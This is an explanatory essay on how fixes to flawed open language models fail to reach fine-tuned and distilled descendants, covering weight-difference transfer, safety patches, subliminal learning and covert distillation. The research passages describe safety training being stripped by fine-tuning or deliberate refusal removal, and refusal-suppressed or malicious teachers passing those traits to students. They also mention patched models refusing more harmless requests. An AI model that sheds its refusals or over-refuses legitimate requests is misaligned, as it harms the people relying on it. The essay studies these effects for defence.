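Software developers have dealt with a similar problem for decades, and the Log4Shell flaw is an unusually well-measured example. Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to record events. In late 2021, security researchers revealed that an attacker could take over a server by getting Log4j to record a specially written line of text. Safe versions came out that December, amid enormous publicity.

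Sonatype runs Maven Central, the main site for downloading Java components, so it can count which versions people download. SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of log4j still being used nearly 3 years later* reported that 40% of Log4j downloads were vulnerable in 2022, and 13% almost three years after the flaw was discovered. Sonatype's *Log4j in 2025* (2025) found that the share was still about 13%, or nearly 40 million of the year's almost 300 million downloads. Among the ten countries with the most developers, it ranged from 8% to 29%.

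Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* (2025) attributes the continued use of vulnerable components more to habit than to a lack of fixes, since about 95% of the vulnerable components that people download have a safer version. Developers choose a component, see that it works and never look at it again. Often they don't know they have it, because it came inside other software. Sonatype sells tools for finding old components, so it benefits from alarming figures, but its explanation fits models well. A model's name sits in working code just as a library's does, and the Activepieces container images can deliver a flawed classifier to people who never chose it.

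Log4j users can find out about a flaw more easily than model users can. Log4j has version numbers that show which copy is newer, and public advisories list the affected versions. Free tools such as Dependabot compare a project's components with those advisories and alert its developers. Nguyen and colleagues found that models have no equivalent, so a program can load a flagged model without any alert. Most behavioral faults don't even have a public list of affected models.

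A Log4j update is also a smaller change than a new set of model weights. It fixes the vulnerability and leaves most of the component as it was, so a developer can test it fairly quickly. New weights can change every answer a model gives. After four years, 87% of Log4j downloads were of safe versions, but the share would probably be lower for a corrected model that offers users nothing beyond the fix.

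People are more eager to upgrade their models than they were to update Log4j, because the Log4j update offered little beyond safety, whereas a new model may also write better code or run faster. A developer would probably reach more people by building a fix into its next popular release than by publishing a repaired version of the old model. But someone whose computer can run only a small model won't benefit from a fix that comes in a much larger one.

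Even the Log4j figures cover only new downloads, so they don't show how many servers still run a copy installed before December 2021. Hugging Face likewise lacks data on the use of models already saved on people's disks. The figure needed for $R(t)$, the share of downloaded use that is on corrected behavior, is therefore still unknown for any major open model.

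## Do fine-tuned descendants keep the flaw, and can they receive the fix?

People who run a downloaded model unmodified can replace it with the corrected version, but people who have fine-tuned it would lose what their training added. A law firm that has fine-tuned a model to draft contracts in its house style, for example, wants a model with both the fix and the style. Someone has to make that model, and the base model's developer usually has neither the firm's training data nor its fine-tuned weights.

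### Why a fix stops at the base

Fine-tuning starts from a copy of the base model's weights and usually produces a complete new model that runs without the base. The new model therefore starts with any flaws the base had when it was copied, and later changes to the base don't reach it.

Adapters are a partial exception, because they are small files of changes that a program adds to the base weights each time it loads the model. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that about half of the models made from the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 were adapters, and that adapters are far more common among the descendants of newer models such as Llama 3. If a developer put corrected weights in the base's old repository, an adapter that doesn't pin a revision would load on top of them. But if the developer releases the correction under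 a new name, as DeepSeek did with R1-0528, the adapters still load on the old base.

### How large the families are

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family links among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. In one typical example, the family of IBM's Granite 3.1 had 147 members over five generations. The base model had 18 children, 13 of them compressed copies and five fine-tunes. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had children of their own.

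Most model families are broad and shallow, although a few chains run to nearly 40 generations. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, 7% of downloads on Hugging Face go to models at least two steps from a base. Most owners in a broad family worked directly from the base, so a fix has to pass down only one step, but it has to reach many people. An owner in a long chain may have to wait for the owners of several earlier models to update theirs first.

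The timing of a fix also affects how many descendants inherit it. The ten largest families grew slowly at first, then quickly, then leveled off. A fix released before the rapid growth will be in the base that most people copy, but if it comes out a year later, most of the descendants may already exist.

Developers often can't tell which models descend from theirs. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TensorDex*, examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026, and only 25.8% listed the model's family. Even among the fifth with the most downloads, 54.3% lacked this information, as did more than 88% of rarely downloaded models. A year earlier, Horwitz and colleagues had found that fewer than 30% of models had a listed parent, so record-keeping doesn't seem to be improving. Existing records are sometimes wrong because people copy a description from another repository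 without correcting it.

Lan and colleagues also estimate that 99.6% of the models on the site are fine-tuned. That figure looks too precise, because most models record no parent and some of those may be small models trained from scratch. Still, descendants far outnumber base models. Laufer and colleagues counted only recorded links, so the real families must be larger than the ones they mapped.

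If a developer adds a warning to a base model's card, the page that describes the model, someone who reads only a descendant's card may also never see it. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's card is about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of descendants have cards whose wording suggests a program wrote them.

### Which traits survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a descendant keeps most of what its base learned. *Inherited Weights* (2026) draws on earlier research to list what passes down, including the model's knowledge, associations, cultural defaults and tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model reads. The list also includes hard-to-see problems, such as memorized training data and backdoors. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *One Leak Away* that fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses from their pretrained base.

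Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested inheritance by fine-tuning two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own set of instructions and on the other's. They repeated each run three times with different random settings and measured 32 cognitive biases. One of these is the framing effect, where a model prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate.

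Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. OLMo and T5 have different designs, which could exaggerate the influence of the base, but the pattern also held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned. Someone who fine-tunes a biased base model therefore can't count on good fine-tuning data to remove the bias.

Some of these biases hardly show until somebody fine-tunes the model. T5 scored about zero on a test of whether it accepts valid arguments more readily when their conclusions are believable. After its usual fine-tuning it scored 0.50, where 1 is the strongest possible bias. Itzhak and colleagues think pretraining leaves a hidden tendency that fine-tuning brings out. If they are right, a developer could test a pretrained base, find no bias, and still pass one on to the models fine-tuned from it.

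Sycophancy follows a more complicated pattern. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tracked it through 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of open models. They gave each checkpoint a short moral story and a verdict they had written in the model's name, then had a user push back. In one story, someone bakes peanut cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Hermes 3, a descendant of Llama 3.1, reversed its verdict 12% of the time after a neutral remark and 94% of the time after the user stated the opposite opinion.

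In most model lines, the model already gave way to users before post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Post-training raised or lowered how much it gave way overall, usually modestly, but largely determined which questions it gave way on. For the assistant Tülu 3 8B, knowing how the model behaved one training stage earlier removed 85% of the remaining error in predicting those questions, while knowing how a different assistant made from the same base behaved removed only 19%.

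A developer who fixes sycophancy in its own assistant may therefore not have tested the questions on which other people's assistants are sycophantic. But a model that a company lightly fine-tunes from the finished assistant will probably keep most of the assistant's weak spots, since Huang and Cai found that neighboring stages of post-training shared most of theirs. They studied developers' own training stages, though, rather than customers' fine-tunes.

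### How fine-tuning weakens safety training

Good behavior passes down less reliably. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can make a model comply with more harmful requests even when the new examples are harmless and the person training it means no harm. One explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, such as "I can't help with that", so a little fine-tuning on examples that always answer helpfully can undo it.

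Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, looked for this damage in models published on Hugging Face. They used a safety score on which a model that never complied with a harmful request would get 100. The chat version of Llama-3.2-1B scored 55.8, and eight related models averaged 50.9.

The average overstates the accidental damage. One of the eight is the original pretrained Llama, which never had the chat version's safety training, and another is a version whose maker deliberately removed its refusals. Without the pretrained model, the average loss falls from 4.9 points to 3.1, and one model accounts for about two thirds of the remaining loss. Another model, Vikhr-Instruct, was 6 points safer than the base.

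Four descendants of Qwen3-1.7B were slightly safer than their base on average, but the changes varied widely. Sushi-Coder's safety score fell 13 points, while Qwen3-1.7B-FC's rose 18. All four refused more harmless requests than the base. Their average score for accepting such requests was 26.3, compared with 46.4 for the base.

The same thing could happen to a correction, since developers make many corrections through further training of this kind. Someone who fine-tunes the corrected base may partly undo the fix without noticing, so each descendant of that base still needs its own test.

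### Repeating the fine-tuning

The most obvious way to deliver a fix is to fine-tune the corrected base model on the original fine-tuning data. For a small model, this isn't very expensive. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.0 8B separately in Turkish, Malagasy and Sinhala, using roughly 15,000 examples per language and four data-center GPUs.

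The owner needs the old data to repeat the fine-tuning. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* that privacy rules or storage limits may have forced the owner to delete it. A hobbyist may also have lost the settings or no longer be interested. Anyone who has built on another person's fine-tune needs that person to repeat the work first, or needs that person's data as well as their own.

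### Adding the weight difference

An owner without the data can try arithmetic instead:

$$\text{new descendant} = \text{old descendant} + (\text{corrected base} - \text{old base})$$

The computer does this separately for every weight. The part in parentheses is the change the developer made to fix the base, and the owner makes the same change to the descendant without any training.

A toy model shows how applying a base model's fix to a fine-tuned copy can work or fail. Suppose a model has only two weights, $a$ and $b$, and shows a fault whenever $a \times b$ exceeds 1. The developer fixes the base by lowering $b$ by 0.6. Two owners have fine-tuned the old base, one lightly and one heavily, and both make the same change to their own models.

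| Model | a | b | a × b | Fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Corrected base | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | No |
| Light fine-tune | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | Yes |
| Light fine-tune with the change | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.88 | No |
| Heavy fine-tune | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Heavy fine-tune with the change | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | Yes |

Both owners made exactly the right change to the weights, but it removed the fault only from the model that had stayed close to the base. Real models also multiply weights together through dozens of layers, so the method is safest when both the fine-tuning and the fix are small.

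The models also need the same architecture, so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. That isn't enough if the developer trained the new base from scratch, because the two bases may then do the same job with different weights. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues try to solve this by reordering the parts of one model to line up with the other. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, keep only the parts of the old fine-tuning that suit the new base, which worked better than plain addition. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) tries to carry fine-tuning between models of different sizes. These methods don't help with a distilled student, because its weights need not descend from the teacher's.

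Finally, the owner needs both versions of the base. A developer that deletes the old weights to stop them spreading, as Runway did with Stable Diffusion 1.5, also removes a file that owners need for the subtraction. The developer could publish the difference between the two versions instead, but anyone with the corrected base could subtract that difference to recover the flawed one.

If an owner merged two parent models by averaging their weights equally, and the developer of one parent later corrects it, the owner should add only half of the difference between that parent's corrected and original weights. Horwitz and colleagues found merging about 35 times as common among language models as among image models, so this case comes up fairly often with language models.

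### Does the arithmetic work on real models?

Lin and colleagues tested the method on two versions of Meta's Llama 8B. They added the weight changes that had turned the pretrained Llama 3.0 into an assistant to the pretrained Llama 3.1. This gives the same weights as adding the differences between the two pretrained models to the Llama 3.0 assistant. The table compares the result with Meta's own assistants.

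| Model | School math | Competition math | General knowledge | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 assistant | 81.1 | 28.8 | 64.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 with the 3.0 changes | 79.8 | 29.9 | 65.1 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 assistant | 86.5 | 50.3 | 72.9 | 80.5 |

The fine-tuning transferred very well. The test is weaker evidence of whether an improvement in the base reaches the descendant, because the two pretrained versions scored nearly the same.

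The language models are more informative on this point. Lin and colleagues moved each language's fine-tuning from the Llama 3.0 assistant to the 3.1 assistant, then tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions in that language.

| Language | 3.0 base | 3.0 fine-tune | 3.1 base | 3.1 base with the 3.0 fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malagasy | 23.1 | 30.8 | 27.6 | 32.3 |
| Sinhala | 23.3 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 32.3 |
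| Turkish | 30.8 | 43.2 | 27.7 | 43.2 |

In Sinhala, the base model improved by almost 10 points between versions, and the updated descendant scored about 3 points higher than the old one, so some of the base's progress carried over. In Turkish, the base got worse, but the updated descendant did not. The gains are small, and guessing scores about 25 on this test, so the results are encouraging but not conclusive.

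Lin and colleagues also found that transferring fine-tuning changes between versions that are too far apart can ruin a working model. They took five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B, three from its first stage and two from its second, and fine-tuned each on the same math problems. The last checkpoint scored 65.5 on school math without fine-tuning and 75.5 with its own. When they instead added the fine-tuning changes from the checkpoint just before it, it scored 77.1, but with the changes from the earliest checkpoint, it scored 19.6.

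A correction should usually be fairly easy to transfer to fine-tuned descendants, because developers often make one by training the existing model a little further, which keeps the corrected base close to the original. A fix that arrives only in the next generation of models is much harder to transfer. Even between closely related models, nobody can reliably predict whether a transfer will work. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) used weight differences to transfer another kind of training and found that this worked for some models and not for others. The paper calls predicting when it works an open problem.

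None of these tests involved removing a fault, but a method called RESTA comes closer. It involves training a deliberately unsafe version of the base model, subtracting its weights from those of the safe version, and adding the difference to a descendant. When Han and Takahashi did this to their eight Llama models, the average safety score rose by 5.9 points with little effect on other abilities.

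RESTA worked less well on heavily altered models. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) applied it to versions of Llama 3.1 8B that they had fine-tuned on harmful examples. It raised the share of safe answers from 18% to 99% in a model fine-tuned on 100 examples, but only from 10% to 15% in one fine-tuned on 500 examples from another dataset. The datasets differ in more than size, but the result fits the toy model, where the same change fixes a lightly fine-tuned model but not a heavily fine-tuned one.

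### Patching the descendant itself

Han and Takahashi's own method, the Safety Direction Adapter (SDA), doesn't need an old and a new base. It looks for an internal signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones in the safe base, then strengthens that signal in the descendants. It has three steps:

1. Give the base many harmful and harmless prompts. For each prompt, record the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, just before it answers.
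2. Average the states for each group and subtract one average from the other. Scale the result to length 1 and call it $v$, the safety direction.
3. In chosen parts of the descendant, replace each block of weights $W$ with $W + \lambda v (v^\top W)$.

The formula multiplies the block's output along $v$ by $1 + \lambda$ and leaves the rest unchanged. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a signal of 5 becomes 6. The patch can therefore only amplify a signal the descendant still produces, which may be why uncensored models tended to respond less to it in the tests on larger models.

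Finding the direction for a small model takes one or two minutes on an old graphics processor. The owner of any fine-tune of the same base model can then load or remove the patch like an ordinary adapter.

Han and Takahashi tested SDA with 12,538 prompts from 15 public benchmarks. The table shows the average change in points for the descendants of four base models. Higher is better in every column.

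| Base | Descendants | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

On the small Llama models, the patch more than made up for the safety lost in fine-tuning. On the larger models, the gains came with bigger losses elsewhere, mostly more refusals of harmless requests, and the largest ended up slightly worse on average. RESTA matched SDA's average gain on the small Llama models, improving safety less but making them a little more willing to answer harmless questions.

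Despite the averages, three of the eight small Llama models scored worse overall with the patch. Han and Takahashi found the direction again for one of them, Vikhr-Instruct, using ordinary instructions as the harmless prompts, and this turned a loss of 1.8 points into a gain of 0.5. The recipe can clearly be improved, but an owner can't assume that a patch that works on one descendant will work on another.

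The measurements are also rough. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22% of them. On the small models, relying on a single judge could turn a measured safety gain into a loss. The direction was found and tested with different prompts from the same benchmarks, so the patch may do less against unfamiliar requests. Han and Takahashi didn't test it against attackers who adapt to it. They also warn that reversing the patch would weaken a model's refusals, and plan to review the patches for misuse before releasing them.

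SDA brings a descendant's behavior back toward that of a safe base. If the base itself has the fault, the developer has to correct it first. Refusal is also a convenient target because a single direction captures much of it, which may not be true of a habit like flattery.

Li and colleagues' method, TRACE, trains a patch instead of calculating one. It fine-tunes a copy of the base model on a mixture of harmful and ordinary examples and, after each step, trains the patch to restore refusals without reducing performance on the ordinary tasks. The patch therefore learns to work on both lightly and heavily damaged models. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, every patched model gave safe answers at least 94% of the time, and accuracy on the owners' tasks stayed within 1.7 points of its previous level.

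TRACE assumes that a provider hosts its customers' fine-tuned models, so the provider can patch all of them without asking anyone. This approach would suit services like the one OpenAI is closing. The same patch could work on downloaded descendants, but each owner would have to install it.

### Finding the descendants

To offer a fix to the owners of fine-tuned models, a developer has to find those models, and most have no recorded parent. The text of the model card sometimes helps. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a simple program that guesses that the first other model named in a card is the parent. It was right in 54.2% of cases, compared with 44.2% for a system that predicts parents from known links between models. All the test cases had a known parent, though, so the program would probably do worse on undocumented models.

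A model's weights carry evidence of its ancestry that is harder to fake or lose. Developers set the weights to random numbers before training, and these leave a pattern that later training doesn't erase. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) uses this pattern as a fingerprint. The method correctly matched five descendants to Llama 2 7B, including one trained on another 500 billion tokens, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. Several earlier methods failed to recognize a model's descendants after further training on code.

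Each match was strong enough that chance would produce it less than 1% of the time. That is good evidence about one suspicious model, but a search of all of Hugging Face would need a stricter standard, since a 1% error rate across 2.75 million models would produce about 27,500 false matches. Computation is less of a problem for a developer looking for the descendants of one base model, who needs only one comparison per candidate. Mapping every family by comparing all possible pairs would take nearly four trillion comparisons. Lan and colleagues avoid this by reducing each block of weights to a short summary and comparing the summaries.

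Outsiders can't test the weights of a descendant that a company offers only through an API, but its answers may still contain clues about its base model. Itzhak and colleagues found that models from the same base share a pattern of biases, which might help to identify the base. But Huang and Cai found that models from the same base give way to users on different questions. Behavior is probably weaker evidence of a model's origin than its weights are.

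Even if a developer found every descendant, it couldn't change any of them. Each owner has to install the patch, and some owners have abandoned their models. The others would have to test the result, and Han and Takahashi recommend measuring safety with and without the patch before any high-stakes release. Owners also have a reason not to install it. If the patch makes a model refuse more harmless requests, the model's users will complain at once, while much of the harm it prevents would have happened to strangers.

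## What passes to models distilled from a flawed one?

A fine-tuned model starts from its base's weights, so its owner can sometimes add a correction to those weights. A distilled model, the student, may share no weights with its teacher. It learned from the teacher's recorded outputs, so correcting the teacher later changes neither those records nor the student.

### How Stanford made Alpaca

Alpaca, which Stanford researchers introduced in March 2023, is an early and well-documented example. Its teacher was OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, describe how they made it:

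1. They took 175 instructions and answers that people had written, showed examples from the set to text-davinci-003, and had it write new instructions.
2. They saved about 52,000 instructions with the teacher's answers. This cost less than $500 in API fees.
3. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B to give the same answers. The training took three hours on eight data-center GPUs and cost less than $100.

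Five of the researchers then compared answers from the two models without knowing which model wrote each one. They preferred Alpaca 90 times and its teacher, text-davinci-003, 89 times. Alpaca also inherited its teacher's tendency to give short answers. But it seemed to make up facts more often, so some of a distilled model's faults may come from its base model or its training rather than from its teacher.

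OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 in January 2024, but this did not affect Alpaca or the saved answers. Stanford had closed its public demo long before, partly because the demo's content filters were inadequate. In April 2026, the Chinese code host GitLink still had a copy of Stanford's repository, with license terms for the data and for a file that turns LLaMA into Alpaca. Anyone who has the 52,000 answers can still train a new student model on them.

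If OpenAI had corrected text-davinci-003, the correction would not have reached Alpaca until someone collected new answers from the corrected model and trained Alpaca again. This would have been affordable, at about $600. But OpenAI couldn't have done it for every model trained on the published answers, because it had no way of knowing who had trained one.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

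Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a student can inherit a teacher's flaw even when the developer deletes every training example that shows it. They called the effect subliminal learning in a 2025 paper of that name, which *Nature* published in April 2026 under a different title.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with several animals. For example, they told a teacher model that it loved wolves and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only answers made up of three-digit numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of them. They never gave the student the instruction about wolves. When they asked it questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", it mentioned wolves up to 50.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% before training.

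The filter blocked every word about animals, but the trait still passed through the teacher's choice of numbers, which the instruction had slightly altered. Earlier work that Nief and colleagues cite traced the effect to the few places where the teacher and student would have chosen different digits. Leaving those digits out of the training eliminated the effect.

More harmful traits can pass in the same way. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, instructed a teacher to be malicious and trained its student on numbers alone, after which 29.55% of the student's answers were malicious. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, passed on animal preferences through eight other kinds of data, including lists of minerals and summaries of news stories, after a word filter and a language model had checked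 the data. The strength varied a lot; with the news summaries, for example, a preference for whales passed almost completely and one for giraffes didn't pass at all.

### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. If a teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, whatever the output is about.

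A simplified version of the argument is short. Let $\Delta$ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait, and let $J$ describe how the model's output on some input responds to changes in the weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$. A training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$. To see whether this change points toward the teacher, multiply it by $\Delta$:

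$$\Delta^\top(\eta J^\top J\Delta) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the step brings the student closer whenever the two models' outputs differ.

Suppose a model has only two weights, $a$ and $b$, both equal to 1. It answers a number question with $2a + b$, and the strength of its preference for owls is $b$. Raising $b$ to 2 produces a teacher that answers 4 instead of 3. A student that starts from the original weights and is trained until it also answers 4 ends up with $a = 1.4$ and $b = 1.2$, because training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the answer. The student's preference for owls has therefore risen from 1 to 1.2, even though it was trained only on the number question.

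The theorem covers only one small training step, so it doesn't determine how strong a trait will be after thousands of steps. It also doesn't apply to a student that started from different weights, and training that student on the same numbers may not make it favor owls.

Experiments mostly agree. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that an instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal state in a consistent direction, and that the student learns a similar shift. When the researchers removed this shift while the teacher was writing the numbers used to train the student, almost nothing passed on. The shift is specific to each model. Applying OLMo's own shift for a trait made OLMo worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written under the same trait. Liu and colleagues also measured much weaker transfer between different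 models, though they cite a study in which traits passed between model families through filtered records of AI agents' actions.

Alpaca therefore probably learned little from text-davinci-003 in this hidden way. The risk is greater inside one company or model family, where developers may use one version of a model to generate training data for the next. If they later find a flaw in the old version, correcting that version won't remove the flaw from data it has already generated.

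### Is the effect an artifact?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a side effect of LoRA, a common method for training adapters. In their tests, the effect was strongest with medium-sized adapters and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with this kind of limited training.

The effect also depends heavily on the system prompt. One student trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's usual prompt.

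Egan and colleagues call the effect general, but their experiments also used small adapters, so they don't show whether it occurs when every weight is trained. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models. On the current evidence, hobbyists and small companies are more exposed than a large developer that trains every weight, because LoRA adapters are popular with people who can't afford full training.

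König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, tested a trait closer to a real safety fault than a harmless preference for wolves. They altered a teacher model's internal state, at several strengths, to suppress its refusals, and had it answer up to 1,000 harmless questions. They then trained a copy of the original model on those answers. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each model answered unsafely.

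| Suppression of refusals | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

At the strongest setting, the Qwen teacher became 88 points less safe. Its student was 54 points less safe than the student of the unaltered teacher, so about 61% of the loss passed to the student. The Llama student stayed safe until its teacher had lost nearly all its refusals.

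These students learned from ordinary answers, so they may have picked up an overly compliant manner that a careful reader could have noticed. König and colleagues also trained only small adapters, and they didn't check whether altering the teacher in a random direction would have done similar damage. Still, a developer who screened the questions for harmful topics would have found none.

The student's owner can reduce the transfer. Liu and colleagues limited how far a student could move toward a known trait during training, which cut malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45%. Egan and colleagues developed a method that doesn't require knowing the trait. They trained the same base model on several datasets from one teacher, found the change common to all the results, and removed it. This eliminated the animal preferences with little loss of skill, though they tested it on only one model.

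### Do safety properties pass as readily?

If distillation can pass a teacher model's flaws to a student, it might pass on good behavior too, including safety. Tests of the DeepSeek-R1 family suggest that safety transfers only partly. DeepSeek used R1, a large reasoning model, to write about 800,000 training examples, and trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models on them.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, tested the six models before and after distillation. The figures in the table are percentages. Those for R1 are calculated from their averages with and without R1.

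| | Identifies risky content | Refuses risky requests | Replies responsibly | Replies harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models before distillation | 76.2 | 60.7 | 55.6 | 5.6 |
| Six models after distillation | 74.0 | 59.4 | 50.6 | 3.1 |
| R1, their teacher | 71.4 | 67.6 | 67.2 | 0.7 |
| Six models after extra safety training | 83.1 | 66.9 | 65.9 | 1.6 |

R1 refused more risky requests than any of the six models distilled from it, replied responsibly more often and gave fewer harmful answers. The distilled models learned reasoning from R1 but mostly didn't learn its way of responding to risky requests. All six also became worse at recognizing discrimination.

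More than half of the drop in harmful replies comes from one small mathematics model that had been unusually harmful before. The two models that had given no harmful replies, Qwen 14B and 32B, began to give a few. The test is also Chinese, and its risks include "inciting separatism", so it partly measures compliance with Chinese political rules.

*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (Arrieta and Ugarte, 2025) found that the 70B model in the DeepSeek-R1 family gave unsafe responses to 12% of 1,260 test prompts, compared with 1.2% for OpenAI's o3-mini. The paper didn't test the Llama model that the 70B model was made from, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference distillation caused.

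Distillation can also weaken refusals that the student already had. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, used harmless instructions to train three students that had already been through safety training. Each student learned partly from written answers and partly from the probabilities its teacher assigned to each possible next token. For comparison, Budathoki and colleagues fine-tuned the same students on the written answers alone. For each student, the table shows the percentage of harmful requests it complied with on the test where distillation did it the most damage.

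| Student | Before | After fine-tuning without a teacher | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |

For Gemma and Qwen, training without a teacher did as much harm, so most of the loss seems to come from fine-tuning itself, which often damages safety training. The teachers were also safety-trained, but that didn't protect their students. Leaving out the special markers that normally separate a user's message from the model's answer greatly reduced the damage, but also made the gains in skill smaller.

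Other studies found similar results, with exceptions. *DART* (2026) reports that a student model learned its teacher's reasoning without the unstated limits that kept the teacher's answers safe. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning teacher agreed with stereotypes 10.5% of the time, compared with 4.9% for ordinary assistants, but were much better at protecting private information.

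The choice of training examples probably explains why some of a teacher model's behaviors pass to its student more readily than others. The examples include refusals only if someone asks the teacher for something harmful and keeps the refusal, and people who want a better mathematics model have little reason to do so. A habit such as flattery, however, can appear in answers to almost any question.

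Safety can pass to a student when somebody trains for it. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher altered to refuse almost everything, and its students learned to be safer without refusing harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues repaired the R1 students with about 50,000 examples of safe answers and reasoning, and the models kept most of their skill. A corrected teacher could therefore help correct its students, but only if the students' owners collect examples of the corrected behavior and train on them. Even then the result varies, since *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found a safety gap between teachers and students trained on safety examples.

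### The accusations of 2026

Stanford published what it had done, but a company can also distill a competitor's model in secret. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had done this to them. According to Lawfare, Anthropic blamed Chinese developers and counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 300 times as many exchanges as Stanford used for Alpaca.

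Anthropic and OpenAI also warned that models copied in this way are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the originals. Research on distillation makes this plausible, but it makes the same loss plausible in distillation that everyone considers legitimate. A company that copies a model can also add its own safety training, as Zhang and colleagues did for R1. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to the models they say others copied, so they would benefit from restrictions on cheaper rivals even if safety were not at stake.

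On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the six included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI, and that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. According to Caixin Global (2026), the agencies alleged that DeepSeek had used American models to generate training data for R1, and that Moonshot had trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o and Kimi K3 on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

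China rejected the accusations. When US officials made a similar charge about Kimi K3 in the summer, China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry was defending an industry that the United States was threatening with sanctions, but it is right that distillation is widespread, and the White House largely agrees. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, said that legitimate distillation plays "a vital role" in open innovation and objected only to large-scale, covert copying, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported. This distinction lets the administration act against Moonshot while supporting American open-weight models.

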